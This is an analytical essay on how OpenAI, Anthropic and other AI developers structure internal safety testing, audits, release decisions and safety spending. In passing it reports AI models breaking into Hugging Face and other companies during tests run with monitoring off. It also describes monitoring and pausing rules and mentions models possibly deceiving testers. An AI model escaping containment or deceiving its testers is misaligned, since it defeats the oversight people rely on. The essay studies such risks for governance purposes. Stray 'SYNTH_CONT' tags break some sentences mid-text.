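OpenAI's Superalignment team had less than four years to work out how to make superintelligent systems safe. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that, by that August, only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI were still at the company. Several articles about Preparedness repeat Leike's remark, which he made two years earlier about a research team. The remark is relevant to OpenAI's priorities, but it is not evidence of how the company organises its testers now.

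Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced its end when he left. According to Fortune (2024), its staff went to other teams, and its economic researchers went to the company's new chief economist. OpenAI reportedly did the same with Preparedness two years later, keeping the staff but dividing their subjects among different managers, so that no single group considered those subjects together.

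Mission Alignment is harder to classify. Gizmodo says it "seems to have been" the successor to Superalignment. When Mission Alignment closed, its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

If OpenAI did close Preparedness, it was the fourth safety structure the company took apart. TNW calls it the third, but leaves out Mission Alignment. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* also calls it the third, even though it names all three earlier closures.

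Superalignment and AGI Readiness were not testing teams, which matters more than the number. Their closure shows that OpenAI was willing to break up groups that took a long-term view of safety. It is only weak evidence that the company tested its models less, because the people who measured dangerous capabilities worked elsewhere. Testers lost out indirectly, since they had fewer colleagues whose job was to think about what the results meant for the future.

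### Safety moves under research, July 2026

Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness. Five months later, the organisation above him changed.

On 10 July, WIRED's Maxwell Zeff reported on a staff memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The company's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had run safety teams before, would take over as interim head and report to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

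Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement quoted in ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), he added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

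Faster releases strengthen the argument for placing testers close to the teams that train the models. Testers who hear about a change a week late lose little if the company launches one model a year, but they may lose much of their testing time if it launches one every month or two. Involving testers early is also more useful than involving them late, because changing a training run takes less work than repairing a finished model.

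But faster releases also make divided loyalty more dangerous. aidatumpoint objects that Chen, the new head of the safety function, runs research and does not herself report to safety. A related problem is that an executive who runs both can decide alone whether a model needs more testing, and her superiors may never learn that there was a disagreement. If separate executives ran research and safety, they would have to take such a disagreement to someone above them both, who would hear each side.

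Stan points out that OpenAI had already put safety under a research lead once in the previous two years. The July change restored that arrangement, which suggests the company had not found a lasting structure. The reversal also makes it hard to attribute any success or failure to the new reporting line.

The change coincided with the loss of several experienced people. Achiam left in the same week as the announcement about Heidecke, and Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departure of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been in her post for less than a year. Departures like these harm a mixed structure more than most, because when specialists work under different managers, coordination depends heavily on people who know whom to ask, and changing the reporting lines does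 not replace them.

### Whether Preparedness still exists

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with separate people responsible for biology and for cyber. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

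OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW and the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The spokesperson also called Jain "our head of safety", though in July her title had been interim head of safety systems.

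Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject and put a senior person in charge of each. TNW, which added the denial to its article on 18 August, says this part is undisputed and found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team called Preparedness. When TNW updated its article, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

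The two accounts may be closer than they look. If a team's head has moved to another job and its members answer to different managers, a newspaper can reasonably say that the company has disbanded the team. The company can still reasonably deny this if the same people do the same work under one executive. OpenAI's denial would be more convincing if the spokesperson had named a successor to Scandinaro, but the statement lists only three subject leads and the person above them.

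On either account, OpenAI still has internal safety testing, because it employs people whose main task is to measure dangerous capabilities. It is less clear that anyone below Jain is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole. If nobody is, the most junior person with an overview of that risk is Jain, who also has to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work. Even if the three leads each do excellent work, the 14% problem could still be left to her.

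The denial also changes which of the three structures OpenAI seems to have. Its arrangement looks most like a mixed structure under research, with subject leads, a common superior and the Safety Advisory Group. Because the leads report to the head of safety, the "existing teams" in the Financial Times report may themselves be safety teams. TNW's original article had placed the new owners of the work inside "the teams shipping the product", which would be distributed testing.

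OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could help outsiders tell whether the company has abolished the post of Head of Preparedness. If it has, the post should disappear from the framework, which OpenAI has promised to review at least once a year. OpenAI has also promised to publish any material update within 30 days, with its reasons, but it might decide that this change was not material and therefore did not require an explanation.

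### Two readings of the change

On the worrying reading, OpenAI broke up Preparedness, the team meant to anticipate disasters, just after suffering one. Regulators, reporters and colleagues can hold a named team to account more easily than several specialists who each own part of the problem. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. TNW sees the team's fate as a sign of whether OpenAI regards safety as a side quest.

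On the favourable reading, OpenAI moved its experts closer to the systems they assess. TNW also notes that many security organisations have done the same and considered it an improvement. The subjects require different skills, so a virologist and a hacker may each gain more from working beside engineers who understand the relevant tools than from sharing a manager. The incident at Hugging Face can also support this reading, since a central team existed throughout and did not prevent it.

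The timing of Preparedness's reported closure proves little for either side, because a serious failure gives a company a reason to reorganise whether the new structure is better or worse. In early August, after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical level, so the company could still act on a dangerous result without the old team. But the testers may have done most of their work while Preparedness was intact, and OpenAI did not say who decided to slow the model.

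Later events give the favourable reading some support. On 18 November, OpenAI said that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had also started to require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Whatever happened to Preparedness, the company was still acting on safety concerns months later. In the same post, OpenAI said that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. It did not specify how often cases reach the group, which matters if the group is now the main place where results from different subjects are combined.

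David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years and 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his argument in The Atlantic that the company's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Most of his time there came before the July merger, and for most of it OpenAI had a central Preparedness team. If he is right, that team did not protect its members from the launch schedule, and bringing it back would not be enough to do so.

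The loss of a single owner seems a bigger concern than the division of work by subject. The division has clear benefits, and OpenAI could keep them while appointing one person below Jain to combine the results and take responsibility for them. The appointment would take little effort and would also end the argument about whether the team exists.

The new structure also affects outside assessors. In November, when OpenAI announced which organisations would send embedded assessors, its "frontier assurances lead", Lama Ahmad, spoke for the programme. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The company says that assessors can ask to speak to others. Under a central team,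 one approved contact might have been able to describe the whole testing effort. Now that the work is divided by subject, assessors may need several contacts, whom they must first identify.

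## Independence and the power to stop a release

An organisation chart shows whom the testers work for, but what happens when they object to a launch depends on several powers and protections. A company can grant some of these and withhold others, so calling a testing team "independent" without specifying which ones it has is not very informative.

### Six things to check

The table breaks independence into six parts. The right-hand column applies them to Anthropic, using the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July and the testing practices already described.

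| Part | What to check | Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Does the testers' manager also answer for launch dates? | No public commitment |
| Budget | Can an executive who wants a quick launch cut the team's staff or computing power? | An officer must see that resources are sufficient, but there is no fixed minimum |
| Access | Can testers use unreleased models with safeguards off, and read the full logs? | Yes in practice, for at least some tests |
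| Publication | Who can cut a finding from the public report? | The company can, but it must disclose that it made a cut, and at least 200 employees see the full text |
| Retaliation | What happens to a tester who complains? | Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy |
| Veto or appeal | Can testers block a release, or take their objection to the board first? | No veto, and the board normally hears after the decision |

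The protection from retaliation is the most detailed of these. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not they proved correct. Anthropic expanded the channels in early 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally if something might be a breach. Whistleblower law gives some staff further protection.

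But these channels are for breaches of the policy. Suppose a biologist at Anthropic thinks the chief executive has followed every step correctly and still accepted too much risk. She has no breach to report, but she can put her objection in the internal feedback on the risk report. The board will receive it, but normally only after the chief executive has approved the report. A right of appeal before the decision would help her more than protection from retaliation.

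A testing team's power to veto a release depends on what the team can see and who controls its budget. A veto is of little use to testers who cannot see the model's logs, because they won't know when to use it. If the executive responsible for the launch sets the testers' budget, they may run out of time before they find a reason to object.

### Who decides after a test

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, testers and other experts prepare the evidence, and senior executives decide whether to release a model.

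| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A report on the model's capabilities and, where needed, one on its safeguards | A risk report that subject experts draft |
| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | The experts, with comments from colleagues and usually from outsiders |
| Decision | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversight | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and, for EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

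At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. After judging the safeguards, it can recommend deployment, request more evidence that they work, or propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This discourages needless delay, but it also means that anyone proposing a long delay has to explain why a smaller measure would not be enough.

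The advisory group sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them. The first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, allowed the board to overrule senior management, as Schuett noted in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). A board can only reverse decisions it is told about, so this power is worth less if some cases never reach the advisory group, as OpenAI's wording from November 2026 suggests.

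Anthropic gives the final decision to two people but has no published rule for what happens if they disagree. If both must agree, the Responsible Scaling Officer can block a release, which is the closest thing to a veto at either company. This officer also interprets the policy, oversees its resources and receives complaints about breaches of it. These duties give the officer the authority to support testers but also mean that much depends on one person's judgement.

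The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Normally the chief executive and the officer inform the board and the Trust after approving a risk report. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report themselves if Anthropic thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and a major reason for going ahead is that its own models add little to that risk. This rule covers the cases where a testing team is perhaps most likely to lose the argument, because executives can point to a competitor taking the same risk.

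OpenAI has a similar exception, but it relies on conditions instead of extra approval. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are useful only if compliance is checked by someone other than the executives who want to launch.

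Anthropic's testers also have a weaker promise to appeal to than the company's original commitment to pause. Since the 2026 rewrite, the company has committed to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but testers can't hold it to that as they could to a rule.

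Google DeepMind's capability levels determine when the company should act, but not who makes the decision. Schuett described one of its safety bodies, the Responsibility and Safety Council, as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles. He relied on a 2023 document that predates the company's newer thresholds, so his description doesn't establish who now approves a release, who can overrule that person, or whether the same checks apply to internal use.

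### Models that only employees use

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, surveyed developers about the broad internal deployment of their frontier models. OpenAI cited the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires for Critical models, but said it had no such models at the time.

The other companies in the survey were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. One of them had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for external release. Three of the five companies also differed on when external safety tests took place. One had completed them before broad internal deployment, another only afterwards, and the third had completed the tests for hacking, scheming and a model's awareness of its own situation beforehand. These are the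 companies' own descriptions of their rules and do not show how well the companies followed them.

OpenAI's framework went a little further than its survey answer by also covering major AI agents that only employees use, if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems. The narrower *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in May 2026, covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

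OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the Critical level. The company also acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every use of a model with tools. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

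If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof. A tester who wants to delay a release has to persuade the leadership, but here the work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe. However, this power applies only to a run that has triggered an alert, not to a model that a tester considers too dangerous to train or release.

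OpenAI now requires safety reviews between stages, including before internal use and before release. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that somebody at the company can stop a launch, though OpenAI did not say whether the testers had asked for this.

Anthropic's checks on internal models are partly retrospective. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model may pose significantly greater risks than earlier models from misalignment or automated research. A later risk report must explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. These rules make it harder to hide a bad decision, but employees may have been using the model for weeks before anyone outside the company can object.

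Rules for deployment can also fail to cover the tests themselves. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual monitoring when they broke into three companies. Testers have to turn off a model's refusals for some tests, but they have much less reason to turn off the monitoring that would detect an escape.

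### The three lines model

Most listed companies, and banks in particular, use a scheme for dividing up responsibility for risk that the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. Schuett explains the roles:

- **First line:** the people who provide the product. They run the risk and remain responsible for managing it.
- **Second line:** specialists who help them, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
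- **Third line:** internal audit, which stays out of daily operations and reports to the board on whether the company's risk management works.

External auditors and regulators are more independent than any of these groups.

At an AI developer, the engineers who train and release models belong to the first line. Schuett does not assign testers to a line, and where they belong depends on the work they are doing. A tester who examines a half-trained model so that the engineers can fix it is doing first-line work, because she is helping to make the product. If she later tests the finished model with questions the engineers have never seen, and gives her results to the people who decide on release, she is doing second-line work. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team probably does both, since its findings influence training decisions and the company's judgement of a model's risk.

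A tester can create a risk as well as measure one. A tester who gives a model hacking tools and turns off its safeguards is responsible for keeping it contained, just as an engineer is responsible for a training run. She is in the first line for that risk, so someone else should check the containment.

The distinction matters because a board may think it has a second line when it does not. If a tester recommends a change to a model's training in June and assesses the finished model in August, she is partly judging her own advice and may be slow to see that it failed. The company could give the assessment to a colleague who had no part in the training. This would be easier for hacking, where a company can employ many testers, than for biology, where it may have only a few qualified people.

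Internal audit does a different job from either kind of tester: it checks their work. A testing team might tell the board that a model failed a dangerous task in all 60 attempts. An auditor would ask whether 60 attempts are enough, whether the elicitation was adequate, and whether anyone left out other attempts. A testing team therefore cannot serve as its own internal audit, however independent it is of the engineers.

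### The case for internal audit

Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues that frontier developers need an internal audit function. None seemed to have one when he examined public information about them, though he allowed that some might have arrangements they had not made public.

His argument starts with the weaknesses of internal testing. Developers may fail to test for some abilities, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model during training are often the ones building it, so they have a reason to play down a worrying result. Most tests also examine only what a model does and not why, which is a problem if the model can deceive its testers. An auditor could examine how staff choose their tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. The auditor could also check whether the company follows its safety framework,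 since a promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate gives everyone involved a strong incentive to find them adequate.

Schuett also thinks internal audit would keep the board better informed. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because some members felt he had withheld important information from them. Schuett does not claim that an auditor would have prevented this, and the details remain disputed. His third argument is that internal audit could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, because it does not answer to management.

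Most of the evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Financial auditors can also check accounts against an established standard, whereas nobody has yet developed a comparable method for auditing frontier AI.

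In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance with the first version of its policy, which gives a better idea of what an auditor might find. One round of evaluations had finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these shortcomings posed minimal risk.

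Any competent auditor could have found the missed deadline, but finding the weak elicitation and judging whether it mattered takes someone who understands how to test models. Anthropic now plans a third-party review about once a year, but it will cover compliance with procedures, not the quality of the outcomes. Internal audit would add the most if it could also examine the technical work.

Schuett sets out three limitations:

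- **Friction.** Audits take up the time of executives and researchers, and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an auditor who found flaws might have added weeks or months. He replies that rushed releases are costly too, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak, because an audit of risk management might not have caught a chatbot's factual errors.
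- **Capture.** Auditors are supposed to be independent of senior management, but executives often find informal ways to influence them. Schuett therefore wants external auditors and independent red teams as well.
- **Dependence on able people.** Few candidates know both AI and auditing. He suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

He considers these limitations manageable, and I think he is right about friction, since a company that cannot spare a few weeks to check its evidence is probably releasing too quickly. The shortage of able people is more serious. An auditor who cannot tell good elicitation from bad may reassure the board when it should be worried. Even a very good auditor can only report to the board, so internal audit would give testers a way to reach the directors but no power to stop a release.

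### Sourcing, frequency and access

A company that accepts Schuett's argument still has to decide who will do the audits, how often, and what the auditors may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the main options.

| Choice | Options | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Employees; an internal head of audit with external specialists; an external provider | Employees make leaks less likely, but outsiders may be more independent |
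| Frequency | Yearly; half-yearly or quarterly; when a need arises; continuous | Frequent audits stay relevant, but disrupt the work of developers and safety teams |
| Access | Policies and organisation charts; internal reports and system designs; interviews, incident records and test results; logs, code and infrastructure | Technical access gives better evidence, but increases the security risk |

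They see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with external specialists. The head of audit can see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need. The specialists make the audit work more credible and supply skills the company may lack. This would also ease the shortage of people who know both fields, because no single person would need to.

How often audits should happen depends on what the auditors are examining. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest, as people discover new jailbreaks and better prompts. Access controls and monitoring systems change more slowly, and the rules about who decides on a release change least. An annual audit may therefore be enough for a company's decision-making rules, but it would be much too slow for tests of a model's behaviour, because major models come out roughly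 every 110 days.

Deciding how much access to give auditors is the hardest of the three choices, because the logs that would show whether a test was sound may also contain dangerous biological information or trade secrets. A company can reduce the risk by giving auditors different levels of clearance, limiting how long they have access, or having them work in a secure environment. It shouldn't restrict them to policies and summaries, because an auditor could use those to confirm that the Safety Advisory Group met before a launch, but not that anyone had told the group about a failed test.

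## Why developers build these teams, and how much they put into them

Testers and auditors cost money, and their findings can delay a product, but OpenAI and Anthropic hired their first testers before any law required it. A company's statements about its motives are weak evidence. Better evidence comes from cases where acting on a motive was expensive, or where no other motive could explain what the company did.

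### Harm, customers and lawsuits

The simplest reason for testing is to avoid doing harm. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its founders said they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They were describing their own motives to people they wanted to invest.

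Developers also have selfish reasons to avoid incidents. Anthropic warned in the same filing that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". An incident can also interrupt the company's work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* notes that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face.

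Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that safety is good for business. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same qualities to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic says in its S-1 filing that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

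Amodei's argument works better for some dangers than for others, because customers mostly pay for safety they experience themselves. The worst harms would fall on other people. A hospital will pay for a model that does not invent drug doses, but it gains little from knowing that the same model cannot help a stranger make a pathogen.

Events in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that safety records had little influence on sales. Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened in the same period. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes this to the practical quality of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies, so customers could not switch to a rival with a clean record.

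Developers may also build these teams because they fear lawsuits. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Test results could help a developer show a court that it took reasonable care. But they could also be evidence that its staff knew about a danger before launch, so fear of lawsuits may make a company more careful about both what it releases and what it writes down.

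The filing is poor evidence of what motivates Anthropic, because companies have to disclose their risks before they sell shares. Its risk section is unusually long, though, at 93 of 335 pages (28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing.

### Recruits and founders

Some people who can build frontier models care a lot about safety and may refuse to work for a company that does not. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

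Losing such people can be very expensive. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, which is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026.

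Safety researchers hired for their convictions may later resign and denounce the company. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, when he resigned and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

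Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product or any customers to reassure, which is the best evidence that its founders were acting on their own convictions. In 2023 the founders said they had left OpenAI to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. They also believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, so the same conviction led them to hire testers and to build more models that needed testing.

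It is less certain whether those convictions will survive a stock market listing. The founders together control a share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, so outside shareholders cannot easily force them to cut the testing budget. But Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision and wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

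### Pledges and regulation

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed White House commitments that included testing their models internally and externally before release. Sixteen months later, Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that all seven said they were testing their models, though Inflection sent only a general statement. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness team, which it had set up three months after signing. Anthropic had begun working with biosecurity experts before the pledge. The pledge may therefore have sped up the creation of these teams without being the original reason for them.

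In May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to assign sufficient resources to the work. The Seoul pledge is closer to a promise to staff a testing team than the White House one, but a company could satisfy either without a permanent team, and neither has a penalty for breaking it.

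Developers may also test their models to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. In September 2026, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace the technology safely on their own. That argument is easier to make if the companies employ testers. This motive is inferred, since none of the companies states it.

David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team, told a Senate committee in 2024 that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth". He also said that technology companies work behind the scenes to weaken bills while their executives call for regulation. Amodei said publicly in 2024 that mandatory testing would soon be necessary, and he called for government regulation again in 2026. These statements don't fit the theory that developers test to avoid regulation. Companies must also now do some testing to comply with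 the law.

### Why a company may still spend too little

Most of these motives depend on how much a disaster would harm the company, which is usually less than the total harm it would cause. A simple model shows how much this difference can matter.

Suppose that an untested model has a probability *p*₀ of causing a disaster that costs *H*. Testing lets the company find and fix dangers, but with diminishing returns. If the company spends *x*, the probability falls to

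*p*₀ · e^(−*x*/*k*)

The constant *k* measures how expensive it is to reduce the risk. Each additional *k* dollars cuts the remaining probability by about 63%. If the company bears only a share *s* of the harm, its total expected cost is

*x* + *s* · *H* · *p*₀ · e^(−*x*/*k*)

It should keep spending as long as another dollar of testing reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. The best amount is therefore

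*x*\* = *k* · ln(*p*₀ · *s* · *H* / *k*)

or nothing at all, if the formula gives a negative number. The table uses a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster, with *k* at $50 million.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Its best spend on testing | Chance of disaster that remains | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (society's best choice) | $184m | 0.05% | $50m |
| 10% | $69m | 0.5% | $500m |
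| 5% | $35m | 1% | $1bn |
| 2.5% or less | nothing | 2% | $2bn |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true values. In this example, a company that bears a tenth of the harm spends $115 million less than would be best for society, which makes the chance of disaster 10 times as high as it would be with the best level of spending. The shortfall equals *k* · ln(1/*s*), so it does not depend on the size of the disaster, as long as the company spends something. If the company learns that the danger is twice as great, it will spend more on testing, but the best amount for society will rise by the same amount.

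The most important thing the model omits is the cost of delay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If releasing a model two weeks late cost the company 5% of its revenue over those weeks, it would lose about $128 million, nearly twice the $69 million it would spend on testing in the example. If every dollar of testing also cost a dollar in delay, the company's optimal testing budget would fall to $35 million. Society also loses when people have to wait for a useful model, but much less if they buy a similar one from a competitor.

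The model also omits reputation, which would increase spending. If the disaster cost the company another $10 billion in lost customers and staff, the company would have $20 billion at stake instead of $10 billion, and its best spend would rise to about $104 million. The "race to the top" is in effect an attempt to increase this stake. Founders who care about the victims, and not only about the company's losses, will also spend more than the formula predicts.

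A company can lose no more than its entire value to lawsuits and a damaged reputation. A company worth $1 trillion can bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster, so financial incentives are weakest for the worst dangers. Some of the damage to reputation would also fall on other developers, as Anthropic acknowledged in its filing, and a company has little reason to spend money protecting its competitors' reputations.

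### How many people work on safety

Olson (2026) tried to count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March Bloomberg column that Mint also published as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The companies declined to give her their numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees across the four companies, or about 3.4%.

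Glass.ai's figure of 373 includes people who align models with human values, keep them secure or stop them from sending users into psychosis. To be generous, Glass.ai also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, who are outsiders paid for finding flaws. Many of these people don't test models for dangerous abilities, so the number of internal testers is probably well below 373.

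Glass.ai will also have missed people, because someone who designs evaluations full time may list their job only as "member of technical staff". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of its employees whose daily work is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety is part of all its key teams. This may well be true, given how much testing and research overlap there, but outsiders cannot check how many people work on safety if it is part of everyone's job.

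Estimates of the share of staff who work on safety also differ because they use different totals. Google DeepMind's workforce of about 4,000 includes scientists who work on subjects such as protein folding, which lowers the share working on safety but doesn't make its chatbots less safe. At Anthropic, technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce in a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If testers had remained 5% of the technical staff, their share of the whole company would have fallen from 3.05% to 2.8%, even if the company had hired more of them.

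Job advertisements show where companies want to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined openings in early March. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research jobs made up 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's.

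Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety, but judging by their other numbers, OpenAI may have been advertising few testing jobs. Its 21 openings for work on computer chips were 3% of the total, which implies roughly 700 openings in all, about 50 of them in research. Testing jobs would be some of those 50, plus any the study classed as engineering or something else. This is only a rough guide, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and a company that has just filled its testing team will not be advertising for testers.

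### How much computing power goes to safety

Testers need computing power as well as colleagues, since they may have to run a task hundreds of times. Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that developers report how they divide their computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out.

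Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, a biologist who grades answers by hand uses almost no computing power.

Soni describes the 6% and 12% as shares of the money for "safety work", while Ghaffary says the same shares went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring would mostly mean watching models in use, but safety work can also include alignment research and tests before release. We can't tell from either figure how much went to testing, and one week may not be typical of a year.

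OpenAI made a much larger promise in 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of its computing power to safety research through its Superalignment effort. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never gave the team the promised resources. A share that a company measures and publishes is better evidence of commitment than an announcement, even if the announced share is larger.

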